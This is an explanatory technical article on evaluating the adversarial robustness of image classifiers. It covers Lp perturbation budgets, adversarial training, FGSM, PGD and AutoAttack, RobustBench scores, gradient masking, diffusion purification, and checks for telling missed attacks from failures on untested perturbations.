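# Testing robust models on perturbations close to the ones they were trained on

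## Robust models and what their scores measure

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when its inputs are slightly distorted, including by someone trying to make it fail. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, which take the pixel values of a picture and return a label such as "panda" or "truck". A model is usually called robust if it was trained to resist a particular kind of distortion. Its published score usually comes from a test with that same kind, which doesn't measure how well the model handles slightly different ones.

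A classifier without such training is easy to fool. In the best-known case, adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda makes a network classify it as a gibbon, though a person notices no change. The example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) and is reprinted in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). The 2014 paper proposes that the error occurs because many tiny changes add up.

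Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier's preference for "panda" over "gibbon" were a weighted sum of the pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight is 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. If each value moves by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, in the direction that lowers the preference for "panda", each move shifts the sum by only about 0.00004, but together they shift it by 5.9. Moves of the same size in random directions mostly cancel, and typically shift the sum by about 0.015. Real networks are not weighted sums, and Goodfellow and colleagues only hypothesised that networks are close enough to linear for the argument to hold. Their evidence is that a very crude recipe works. One network of the period, a maxout network, misclassified 89.4% of the images they made this way, with an average confidence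 of 97.6%.

### Perturbation sets and budgets

A test has to begin by stating which changes count. Write x for the input, a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and y for its correct label. A perturbation δ is a list of changes to those values that leaves the correct label as it was (a panda under faint noise is still a panda). The perturbation set Δ holds every δ that an attacker, or a test, may use. According to Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a widely used public ranking of robust models, the most studied sets are "balls" of the form

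Δ = { δ : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε }

where ‖δ‖ₚ is an Lp norm, a measure of the perturbation's size, and ε is the budget, the largest size the test permits.

Two norms matter most here. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a picture of four grey pixels, the perturbation (0.03, −0.03, 0.03, −0.03) has an L∞ norm of 0.03 and an L2 norm of 0.06. For the perturbation (0.06, 0, 0, 0), both norms are 0.06. Both perturbations are therefore within an L2 budget of 0.06, but only the first is within an L∞ budget of 0.03.

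The two sets differ more on real images. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values per image, and the usual budgets for it are 8/255 (about 0.031) in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. A change of 0.5 to a single value is within the L2 budget but about sixteen times the L∞ budget. Neither set contains the other, so training a model on one does not cover all the perturbations in the other.

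### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights θ, the numbers it learns, until the average loss on the training images is low. (The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.) Adversarial training puts an opponent into the procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work has followed:

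min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner problem, the maximisation, is to find the perturbation in Δ that gives the current model its highest loss on one image. This is the same problem as attacking a network. The outer problem, the minimisation, is to find weights that make this worst loss small on average (E stands for the average over images and their labels). In practice, the training program alternates between the two. It attacks each batch of images, replaces the originals with the perturbed versions and takes one ordinary training step on them. From here on, "trained perturbations" refers to the set Δ in this formula.

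The formula is attractive because it offers a guarantee. If the worst loss within Δ is small enough for some image, no perturbation in Δ can fool the model on that image, whatever method an attacker uses to find it. The guarantee doesn't cover perturbations outside Δ. Mądry and colleagues worked with L∞ balls and left fuller notions of what looks similar to a person for future research.

### How an attack searches the set

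Nobody can try every perturbation in an L∞ ball, so tests use attacks, which search the ball for perturbations that cause the model to make errors. Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which shows whether increasing each pixel value raises or lowers the loss, and how quickly.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step:

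x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The method moves every value up or down by the full budget, according to the sign of its gradient. It takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. It does not account for any curvature in the loss between the starting point and the edge of the ball.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh at each one. Whenever a step leads out of the allowed set, the projection Π returns the image to the nearest allowed point:

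xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Mądry and colleagues tested how good this search is by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their CIFAR-10 model. Its accuracy was 46% under the strongest attacks in the paper's tests, and the model that RobustBench lists from the paper has 44.04% accuracy under a later, stronger set of attacks. Other defences lost far more accuracy when they were tested with better attacks.

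That battery is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, built so that the evaluator has nothing to tune. It runs four attacks:

- a version of PGD that sets its own step size and maximises the usual training loss (cross-entropy);
- the same with a different loss, based on the margin between the scores of the competing classes, which does not change when a model merely scales its scores up or down;
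- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's output scores and no gradients, with 5,000 queries per image.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts the model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds, because two attacks with the same success rate may succeed on different images. The gradient-based attacks use 100 iterations per run.

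In the documentation of the RobustBench software, Croce and colleagues run part of this procedure on 50 CIFAR-10 images and one adversarially trained model. Before any attack, the model labels 46 of the 50 correctly. A simple PGD attack leaves 29 correct, or 58%. AutoAttack's first attack makes the model misclassify 19 of the 46, leaving 27 correct. The second attack is run on those 27 and causes one more error, leaving 26 correct, or 52%. Fifty images are far too few for a reliable score, but the procedure is the same at full scale.

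The final percentage is the robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the strongest perturbation the test could find in the set. Ideally, it would be the share that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation in the set. Croce and colleagues point out that computing this share exactly for Lp balls is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so the measured figure is an upper bound, which a better attack can lower. Certification methods prove lower bounds, which are often far below the true value.

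### RobustBench and its leaderboards

RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy on fixed sets. Its maintainers evaluate each submission with AutoAttack themselves. If another attack reduces a model's accuracy further, the ranking uses the lower figure. They exclude models that have zero gradients, use random steps or solve an optimisation problem while classifying, because standard attacks tend to fail on these models for reasons other than robustness.

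They also test each model under the threat model used in its training (the statement of which perturbations an attacker may use, and what the attacker knows about the model). Croce and colleagues count testing under a different threat model among the shortcomings of an earlier benchmark. Matching the two makes sense for ranking defences, because a method designed to resist perturbations up to 8/255 should not be marked down for failing at 16/255, which its designers never attempted. Someone deciding whether to deploy the model also needs to know how it handles other perturbations, since attackers outside the benchmark may use them. The L∞ and L2 leaderboards measure only in-distribution robustness, meaning robustness to the perturbations used in training.

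In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 robust models across four of the leaderboards in July 2026. The newest model was from 2024. The table combines his counts with the top entries in Croce and colleagues' documentation. "Clean accuracy" is accuracy on unperturbed images.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Robust models | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
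| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 20 | 84.97% | 95.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 59.68% | 78.62% |

For comparison, a model with ordinary training gets 94.78% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.0% under the L∞ attacks. Adversarial training clearly works against the perturbations it trains for, but it also lowers accuracy on clean images. The models in Bunzel's count score on average 3.5 to 17.5 points lower on clean images than ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, depending on the leaderboard.

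The ranking of the top models depends on the attack used to test them. MeanSparse has the highest score on CIFAR-10 under plain AutoAttack, 75.28%, and Bunzel, who uses the AutoAttack column, ranks it first. An attack adapted to MeanSparse's design lowers its score to 73.10%, and it is second on the RobustBench leaderboard. The leaderboards also don't always include the best results. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack for a billion-parameter model, more than eleven points above the top entry in the table.

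### Common corruptions

Most distortions have no attacker behind them. Cameras shake, fog comes down and software compresses files. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness*, collected such common corruptions into a test called ImageNet-C, which applies 75 of them to ImageNet pictures. The 75 are 15 types at five levels of severity. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, list the types in four groups:

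- noise: Gaussian, shot, impulse
- blur: defocus, glass, motion, zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog
- digital: brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression

CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. Some models have since been trained on distortions in these tests, so the corruptions are not always new to the model being tested.

A corruption score is a model's average accuracy on corrupted images, over all corruption types and severities, while an attack score is its accuracy under the worst perturbation the attack finds for each image. If a model classifies an image correctly under 99 perturbations out of 100, that image contributes 99% to an average-case score but counts as a failure in a worst-case test, provided the attack finds the hundredth. The same model can therefore get very different scores on the two tests. The ordinary CIFAR-10 model with 0.0% under L∞ attack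 scores 73.46% on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10-C, where the best entries reach 92.78%. The L∞ and CIFAR-10-C leaderboards both label their figures "robust accuracy", so readers have to check which kind of test produced a number before comparing it with another.

Success in one kind of test does not reliably carry over to the other. Croce and colleagues tested three L∞-trained models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under the heaviest fog. The models scored between 22.0% and 38.8%, while the ordinary model, which had no defence, scored 74.4%. Fog is an unfavourable case, and according to the same documentation, adversarial training does help on CIFAR-10-C as a whole.

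### What a score leaves open

Li and colleagues distinguish two ways that real-world conditions can differ from a published test. In a threat shift, the test images stay the same and the perturbation changes, for example when a model trained against a budget of 8/255 is attacked with 12/255. In a dataset shift, the images come from a different source or different conditions and the attack stays as it was in training, for example when new photographs of the same ten classes are attacked within the same L∞ ball. Fog can count as either. Li and colleagues treat it as a dataset shift because they fog the image first and then run the attack used in training on the result. In an ordinary corruption test, the fog is the perturbation and no attack follows. An evaluator who changes both the images and the perturbation at once will not know which caused a drop in the score.

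Let Δ be the set of perturbations on which a model's robust accuracy was measured, and let Δ′ be a larger set that contains Δ along with nearby perturbations. These differ modestly in size, shape or construction from the ones the model was trained on, such as perturbations with a somewhat higher budget or from an L2 ball beside the L∞ ball. Any image the model classifies correctly under every perturbation in Δ′ is also classified correctly under every perturbation in Δ, so true robust accuracy on Δ′ can't be higher than on Δ. It can be lower by any amount, down to zero, whatever the score on Δ. People who call a model "robust" because of that score, without naming a set, are making a claim about Δ′, which nobody tested. The question is how far robust accuracy falls between Δ and Δ′.

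## Telling a missed attack from an untested perturbation

Measuring how much robustness falls from Δ to Δ′ requires an accurate score for Δ, and published scores for Δ are often too high. Suppose a test counts an image as robust, and someone later finds a perturbation of that image that makes the model fail. If the perturbation lies inside Δ, the original attack missed it, and the published score overstated the model's robustness to the perturbations it was trained on. If the perturbation lies outside Δ, the score may be correct, and the model has failed to generalise.

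After a missed attack, the evaluator needs a better search and a corrected score. A better search doesn't help with a failure outside the set, so the developer has to train the model differently or claim less for it. A headline such as "simple attack breaks robust model" could describe either case.

### Inside or outside the set

To find out which case applies, subtract the original image from the final attacked one and check whether the difference belongs to Δ. For an Lp ball, that means computing one norm and comparing it with ε. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) gives the general version. A threat function d(x, δ) assigns a number to each perturbation of each image, and the permitted set is

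S(x, d, ε) = { δ : d(x, δ) ≤ ε }

The set can vary with the image x, so the evaluator has to check each image separately.

If n pixel values each change by c, the L2 norm of the perturbation is c√n, which gives the figure of 1.74 for a full L∞ perturbation on CIFAR-10. An L2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over n values allows each to change by 0.5/√n.

| Perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image | L∞ norm | L2 norm | Inside L∞ ball of 8/255? | Inside L2 ball of 0.5? |
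|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 on all 3,072 values | 8/255 | 1.74 | yes | no |
| L2 budget of 0.5, spread over all values | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| L2 budget of 0.5, spread over 255 values | 7.98/255 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| L2 budget of 0.5, all on one value | 127.5/255 | 0.5 | no | yes |
| 12/255 on all 3,072 values | 12/255 | 2.61 | no | no |

An L2 perturbation of length 0.5 therefore fits inside the L∞ ball if it is spread evenly over at least 255 values, about 8% of the image. So when an L2 attack breaks an L∞-trained model, that result alone doesn't show whether the L∞ test missed an attack or never covered the perturbation. The L∞ test should have caught small changes spread across the whole picture, but it could not have caught a few large ones because they lie outside the ball.

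Transforming a perturbation can, but does not always, move it across the boundary of the set the model was trained on. Shifting it one pixel to the right, with the column that falls off the edge reappearing on the left, only rearranges its values, so every Lp norm stays the same. Mirroring it or rotating it by a quarter turn also preserves every Lp norm. Software usually then clips the attacked image to the range from 0 to 1, which cannot make the perturbation larger.

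A rotation by ten degrees is less predictable because the new pixel positions fall between the old ones, so the software has to interpolate. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four nearest values, so the largest change can't grow and the L2 norm usually shrinks. Halfway between four pixels that each changed by 8/255 in a random direction, the typical change is 4/255. Cubic interpolation gives some neighbours negative weights, and a common version can turn changes of 8/255 into one as large as 12.5/255. The same small rotation can therefore keep a perturbation inside the ball or push it out, depending on the image library's interpolation setting.

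All this applies only to shifting or rotating the perturbation itself. Shifting the whole photograph by one pixel changes the values along every edge, so the difference from the original is usually far outside both balls.

A new failure also counts only if the correct label still holds. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes the opposite problem, in which a small perturbation changes an image's class according to human labellers but the model keeps giving the old answer. Its experiments produced such perturbations for adversarially trained and certified models, and in some cases the models provably resist them. An ordinary robustness test counts the old answer as correct, although it is now wrong. These changes are not perturbations in the sense used so far, because they alter the label, but an Lp ball can contain them.

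Suppose a test counts 600 of 1,000 images as robust, and a new attack breaks 150 of them. For 40 of the 150, the new perturbation lies inside Δ, which lowers robust accuracy on Δ from 60% to at most 56%. The other 110 failures bring robust accuracy on Δ′ down to 45%. The fall from Δ to Δ′ is therefore 11 points, but an evaluator who didn't check which perturbations lie inside Δ would have reported 15.

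Even the 110 are provisional, because an image that fails just outside the ball may also fail just inside it, at a point no attack has tried. To check, one can shrink the outside perturbation until it fits inside the ball and search again from there. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* uses a similar idea in an attack that widens and narrows the limit during the search but requires the final perturbation to satisfy the original limit. On 105 robust models, this attack had higher success rates than AutoAttack, and every added success was a failure within the original limit that AutoAttack had missed.

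### A transformed FGSM attack

Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations*, slightly transformed the perturbation from the one-step FGSM attack before adding it to the image. They report that this variant compromises models considered robust to strong attacks such as AutoAttack, including models that do well against ordinary FGSM.

The abstract concludes that current defences may generalise poorly beyond their assumed threat models and that narrow evaluations can inflate their scores. Both can be true of a collection of models, but a model's failure on perturbations outside its threat model is not evidence that its score within the threat model was inflated. To tell which conclusion the failures support, a reader needs to know the transformation, the budget, the models and their accuracies before and after the transformation, none of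 which the abstract gives.

Suppose the transformation shifts the perturbation by one pixel with wrap-around, at the budget AutoAttack used. Every new failure is then one that all four of AutoAttack's attacks missed. That would be odd, because shifting an FGSM perturbation should weaken it. FGSM matches the sign of each change to the gradient at that pixel, and the shift moves each change to a neighbouring pixel. If neighbouring gradients are of similar size and agree in sign three times out of four, and the loss is roughly linear, the shifted perturbation raises the loss only about half as much as the original.

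Earlier work supports this expectation. Adversarial attacks can be sensitive to translation and rotation, so Yao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks*, trained models on transformed attacks, using handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. Transforming the attacks did not by itself affect robustness, but training on attacks designed to survive the transformations improved it by 1.1% to 3.7%.

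A weakened one-step attack should not beat four stronger ones on a model whose gradients are usable. If the models in the August 2025 paper were robust to AutoAttack, it is more likely that the transformed perturbations fell outside the set the models were trained on, for instance by exceeding the training budget. This is an inference from how the attacks work, and the published norms could show it to be wrong. Two measurements would settle the matter. The first is the norm of the difference between each final image and its original, compared with AutoAttack's budget. The second is the same models' accuracy under random noise of the same size. If random noise lowered accuracy as much as the attack did, the gradient would have contributed little to the attack's success.

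### Catastrophic overfitting

A model trained on FGSM perturbations could behave under FGSM much as the abstract describes. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network this way on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. It classified 90.3% of clean images correctly and 95.1% of images under FGSM, but 0.0% under PGD with the same norm and budget. The same network trained with PGD scored 45.8% under PGD but only 56.1% under FGSM, so a comparison using FGSM alone would have favored the wrong model by 39 points.

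Wong, Rice and Kolter named this collapse catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020). It happens because FGSM takes a single step that doesn't account for curvature in the loss. Training is supposed to lower the loss throughout the ball, but it can lower the training loss just as well by bending the loss surface so that the gradient at the original image points to a harmless perturbation. The network then trains on perturbations that do no damage, so its training figures look excellent while its robustness to anything else disappears.

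Wong and colleagues saw accuracy under PGD collapse to zero within a single pass through the training images. Starting each FGSM step from a random point in the ball often prevents the collapse, but whether it does can depend on the step size alone. With this random start, their CIFAR-10 model kept about 46% accuracy under PGD when the step was 10/255 and 0% when it was 16/255.

PGD searches the same ball as FGSM, so all of these failures are inside the perturbation set. The model has learned to resist only perturbations chosen in one way, and shifting its FGSM perturbation by a pixel could well be enough to make it fail. But such a model would also have close to zero accuracy under AutoAttack, so catastrophic overfitting can't explain failures in a model that has been properly tested with AutoAttack.

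Higher accuracy under attack than on clean images, as in the 95.1% against 90.3% above, is a warning sign. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the ball includes the original image. If measured accuracy under attack is higher, the attack is making images easier to classify.

### Gradient masking

Catastrophic overfitting is an accidental case of gradient masking. A defence masks gradients when it hides the gradients an attack needs but leaves the harmful perturbations in place. It can do this by making the loss flat around each image, by including a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values, or by adding randomness, so that the gradient points in a different direction each time it is computed.

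Rounding errors alone can cause masking. Multiplying a network's output scores by 100 doesn't change its answer to any image, so its true robustness stays the same. But it also widens the gaps between scores, which can cause problems for the cross-entropy loss, because that loss turns scores into probabilities. Once the correct class leads all others by about 18 points, single-precision arithmetic rounds its probability to exactly 1. The part of the gradient that depends on that class is the probability minus 1, so it becomes zero. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) find that such floating-point errors often make attacks with this loss overestimate robustness. To avoid this problem, AutoAttack's second attack uses a loss that ignores the scale of the scores.

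Diffusion-based purification is a harder case, and it matters here because Amerehi and Healy list it among the keywords of their August paper. Purification cleans an image before an ordinary classifier sees it. In the diffusion version, the defence first mixes the image with random noise:

x(t\*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as t\* rises, so a larger t\* means more noise. A diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, then works backwards step by step to a clean image. The noise is meant to hide the perturbation, and the denoising is meant to restore only what natural images contain.

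An attacker who wants the gradient of the whole system has to differentiate through every denoising step. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (Amerehi and Healy, April 2025) set t\* to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 and used steps of 0.001, which makes 150 consecutive steps. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, the 2022 paper that made diffusion purification popular, used an approximation called the adjoint method to compute gradients efficiently, and reported better results than adversarial training, often by a large margin. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributed the failure of existing attacks on such systems to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. Attacks can fail for any of these reasons even when harmful perturbations exist.

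Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, in *DiffBreak*, a 2025 conference paper, found several faults in the earlier evaluations:

- The gradient of a random system is an average over its random draws. Earlier attacks averaged over only a few, which made each gradient unreliable. Kassis and colleagues used up to 128 on CIFAR-10.
- A rounding quirk in a standard software library could make the backward calculation use slightly different time steps from the forward one, so that the attack followed the gradient of a system nobody was running.
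- Most studies purified the final attacked image once and recorded whether the classifier was right.

The number of trials changes scores a great deal. If an attacked image is misclassified after one purification in five, a single trial counts it as robust 80% of the time. An attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

With the gradients repaired, AutoAttack did much better than earlier attacks even under the single-trial rule. When Kassis and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications failed, robustness fell below 17.19%. That figure reflects both the better gradients, which exposed failures that earlier searches had missed, and the repeated trials, which older tests did not allow. Whether repeated trials are fair depends on the use. For example, a login system may allow ten attempts, and a camera on a moving car captures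 many frames.

Kassis and colleagues also tested a stricter defence, which purifies an image many times and takes the majority answer. It kept part of its robustness against norm-bounded attacks but scored low against smooth, low-frequency perturbations, which change many neighbouring pixels together. Kassis and colleagues treat these perturbations as a departure from norm-bounded attacks, so the low scores don't show that the defence's norm-bounded figures were wrong.

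The April experiments by Amerehi and Healy show how hard it can be to interpret a purification result. They attacked ImageNet classifiers by altering pixel values and the strength and alignment of an image's frequency components. The attack has no fixed budget but weighs the L2 size of the change against the loss, so the size of the perturbation varies by image. Purification restored much of the lost accuracy, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by an average of 8.62% for one standard network, ResNet-50. The example images in the paper come from attacks on the classifier alone, with purification applied afterwards. An attacker who knows about the purifier would attack both together, and success against an attacker who doesn't know about it is little evidence that purification would work against one who does.

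The August abstract does not explain what role purification played in the experiments. If a purified model failed under the transformed FGSM perturbation, its earlier score may have been too high because the attack used faulty gradients, and the perturbation that fooled it could be well inside the ball. If the model survived, that would be little evidence of robustness unless the attack had gone through the purifier.

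### How far AutoAttack lowered published scores

Missed attacks were common before AutoAttack. When Croce and Hein introduced it in 2020, they ran it on published defences and compared the results with the figures in the original papers. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) summarises the results for the 49 deterministic defences, which always give the same answer for the same image. Robust accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than originally reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in eight.

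AutoAttack searched the perturbation sets the defences' own designers had chosen, so the drops it found are corrections to scores on Δ, and none of them shows a failure to generalise. About a quarter of the defences had scores on Δ that were more than ten points too high. A ten-point drop on a nearby perturbation is therefore hard to interpret if the defence's designers chose and tuned the baseline attack themselves, because the nearby test may have used a better attack.

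The correction was ten points or less for the other 35 defences whose scores fell. Many evaluators had done a reasonable job, but readers could not tell which ones from the published numbers.

### Checks to run first

A few inexpensive checks catch most weak attacks, and they belong before any test on nearby perturbations.

1. Give the attack more steps and more random starting points, and keep going until the accuracy stops falling. A score that still drops when the number of steps doubles is not finished. PGD should also find at least as many failures as FGSM at the same budget.

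2. Run an attack that uses no gradients, such as Square Attack. It has less information about the model than PGD, so with a comparable effort it should break fewer images. If it breaks many that PGD could not, the gradients are misleading, and the PGD score is worthless as an estimate of robustness.

3. Adapt the attack to the defence. If the defence adds randomness, average the gradient over many draws. If it contains a step with no useful derivative, replace that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. AutoAttack uses the same procedure for every model, which makes its scores comparable but also means that a defence can have a weakness it never looks for. MeanSparse, the CIFAR-10 defence that lost about two points to an attack built for its design, is a mild example.

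4. Raise the budget until the accuracy reaches zero. In L∞, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey, because no pixel value is more than 0.5 away from the middle. The model can give only one answer to a grey square, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy cannot be above 10%. At a budget of 1, any image can become any other, and a working attack should bring the accuracy to zero. If it levels off at 30%, the attack is broken. The perturbations at these budgets do alter the correct label, but that doesn't matter, because the check is on the attack and not on the model.

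The last check is easy to automate. The evaluator plots robust accuracy against ε, and the curve should start at the clean accuracy, never rise, and end at zero. If accuracy rises as ε increases, the attack missed perturbations that worked at a smaller ε and are still allowed at the larger one.

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound, so the true value may be lower even if the evaluation passes every check. Passing shows only that the obvious ways of lowering the score no longer work.

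### What newer attack ensembles add

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) contains the most thorough recent comparison with AutoAttack. It tests 30 robust models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. Its attacks search for the smallest perturbation that makes the model fail, while most of the attacks in AutoAttack search for any failure within a ball of fixed radius.

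A smallest-perturbation attack also separates missed attacks from untested perturbations, because it returns a distance for each image. Suppose a model was rated at 8/255. If the attack finds a failure at 7.6/255 on an image that counted as robust, the original test missed it. If the smallest failure it finds is at 9/255, the image still counts as robust at 8/255 for now. One run covers every budget, so the evaluator also gets the whole robust-accuracy curve down to zero.

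Scionis and colleagues built ensembles from a pool of seven attack methods, some with up to five random restarts and some with runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes. They selected the attacks and effort that found the smallest perturbations on 17 of the models, then tested the ensembles on the other 13. The largest ensemble uses 12,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. AutoAttack averaged at most 7,566 queries per image, and far fewer on weak models, because it stops attacking an image once an attack succeeds.

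The table below compares robust accuracy at the standard budgets. Lower figures mean the attack found more failures.

| Dataset and developer | Norm in training | Norm and budget in test | AutoAttack | Largest ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Rade | L2 | L2, 0.5 | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Gowal | L∞ | L∞, 8/255 | 66.5% | 66.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Gowal | L∞ | L2, 0.5 | 64.2% | 62.7% |
| ImageNet, Rodriguez-Munoz | L∞ | L∞, 4/255 | 53.9% | 54.1% |
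| ImageNet, Rodriguez-Munoz | L∞ | L2, 3.0 | 20.3% | 15.5% |

In L∞, the norm most of these models were trained on, the two methods differ by less than one point on each of the 30 models, and AutoAttack is slightly ahead on average for the 13 test models. So for ordinary adversarially trained models, AutoAttack's L∞ scores have held up against six more years of work on attacks.

In L2, the ensemble does at least as well as AutoAttack on 29 of the 30 models. The models on which it finds more than 0.1 points of additional failures all trained on L∞. For the models that trained on L2, the results are practically the same. AutoAttack is thus least reliable on a norm the model did not train on, which is where someone testing nearby perturbations would want to use it. The error overstates how well the model generalises, by 4.8 points in the worst of these cases. Anyone measuring how much accuracy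 models lose on such perturbations should expect to need a stronger attack than the one that produced the original score.

More attack queries can only lower a model's measured accuracy curve, so an evaluator can sometimes reject a candidate model early. If the candidate does worse after 4,000 queries than an established model does after 12,000, more queries can't improve its result, and the evaluator can stop. A candidate that does better after 4,000 queries still needs a longer test to show that it is more robust.

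The ensembles don't replace the earlier checks. Scionis and colleagues note that every attack in their pool relies on gradients, so the results can't be trusted for a defence that masks gradients. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. It is sensible to run both ensembles and count an image as robust only if it survives every attack.

### Is AutoAttack a realistic test?

A different complaint is that AutoAttack is too strong to be informative. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that its perturbations at 8/255 alter images so heavily that a simple detector spots them, so a real attacker would gain little from them.

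The detector uses a Fourier transform to split an image into coarse and fine patterns, then passes the strengths of those patterns to a standard classifier. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the undefended network on 100% of images, but the better version of the input-based detector caught every perturbation. DeepFool, an older attack that looks for the smallest change that works, also succeeded on every image, but the same detector missed 53.33% of its perturbations. AutoAttack's perturbations remained detectable when its budget was lowered, and they became easier to detect at higher image resolutions.

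The detector's published accuracy figures imply that it also flagged about 8% of clean images, if the test used equal numbers of clean and attacked ones. Lorenz and colleagues also did not let the attacker respond to the detector. AutoAttack is designed to fool a classifier, with no mechanism for evading a detector, so its perturbations are weak evidence of what an attacker who knew about the detector would do. Like any other defence, a detector needs to be tested with an attack adapted to it.

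The study also used networks without robust training. Such networks fail under tiny changes, which is why DeepFool's perturbations are hard to see. A robust model fails only under larger perturbations, which the detector might catch as easily as it caught AutoAttack's. The study therefore gives a reason to doubt that attackers would use the full L∞ budget against a non-robust network behind a detector, but no reason to discard an AutoAttack score for a robust model.

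## Finding out which perturbations the model has already met

Once the evaluator has confirmed the model's score on the perturbations it was trained on, they can look for perturbations that are new to it. Adversarial training on the set Δ is only one way a model is exposed to distorted images. Most training programs also apply data augmentation, random changes to the training images such as crops, flips and colour shifts. Many models also start from weights that someone else trained on photographs that may contain blur, noise or heavy compression.

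Suppose two models go through the same adversarial training against L∞ perturbations of 8/255. One starts from random weights and the other from weights pretrained on web photographs, and the second does 15 points better on blurred images. The pretrained model may have handled blur just as well before adversarial training, so the evaluator can't conclude from this result that its L∞ robustness extends to blur. Checking this requires running the blur test on the model as it was before that training.

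The source of a model's ability to handle blur matters when people treat its blur score as evidence about untested perturbations. It needn't concern someone who only wants to know whether the model can handle blur.

### Leaving out the test corruption is not enough

The usual precaution is to keep the exact corruptions in the test out of the training augmentations. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed with a small experiment why this can fail. They trained several CIFAR-10 models, each with augmentations built from one simple transformation, and tested them on motion blur, which none had seen in training. The models trained on geometric transformations still did much better than a model trained on clean images, while those trained on colour changes did no better. The augmentation program overlays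 several transformed copies of a picture, and a few overlaid copies shifted sideways look a lot like motion blur.

To measure this kind of resemblance, Mintun and colleagues gave every transformation a position in a feature space. They took a network trained with only the default augmentation, so that its features would not depend on the transformations under study, and read off its last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which it computes its class scores. Write f̂(x) for that list when the input is image x. The position of a transformation t is then

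f(t) = average over x of [ f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x) ]

The formula averages the shift in features that t causes over 100 images, using the same images for every CIFAR-10 transformation. Two transformations that shift the features in the same way lie close together, even if they change different pixels.

An augmentation scheme generates many different transformations, and a corruption such as random noise also varies from draw to draw. The minimal sample distance (MSD) compares the two:

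d_MSD = min over a ∈ A of ‖ f(a) − average over c of f(c) ‖

Here A is a finite sample of the transformations in the augmentation scheme, c runs over random draws of the corruption, and the bars denote Euclidean length. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, A contained 100,000 transformations and the corruption's position was an average over 100 draws.

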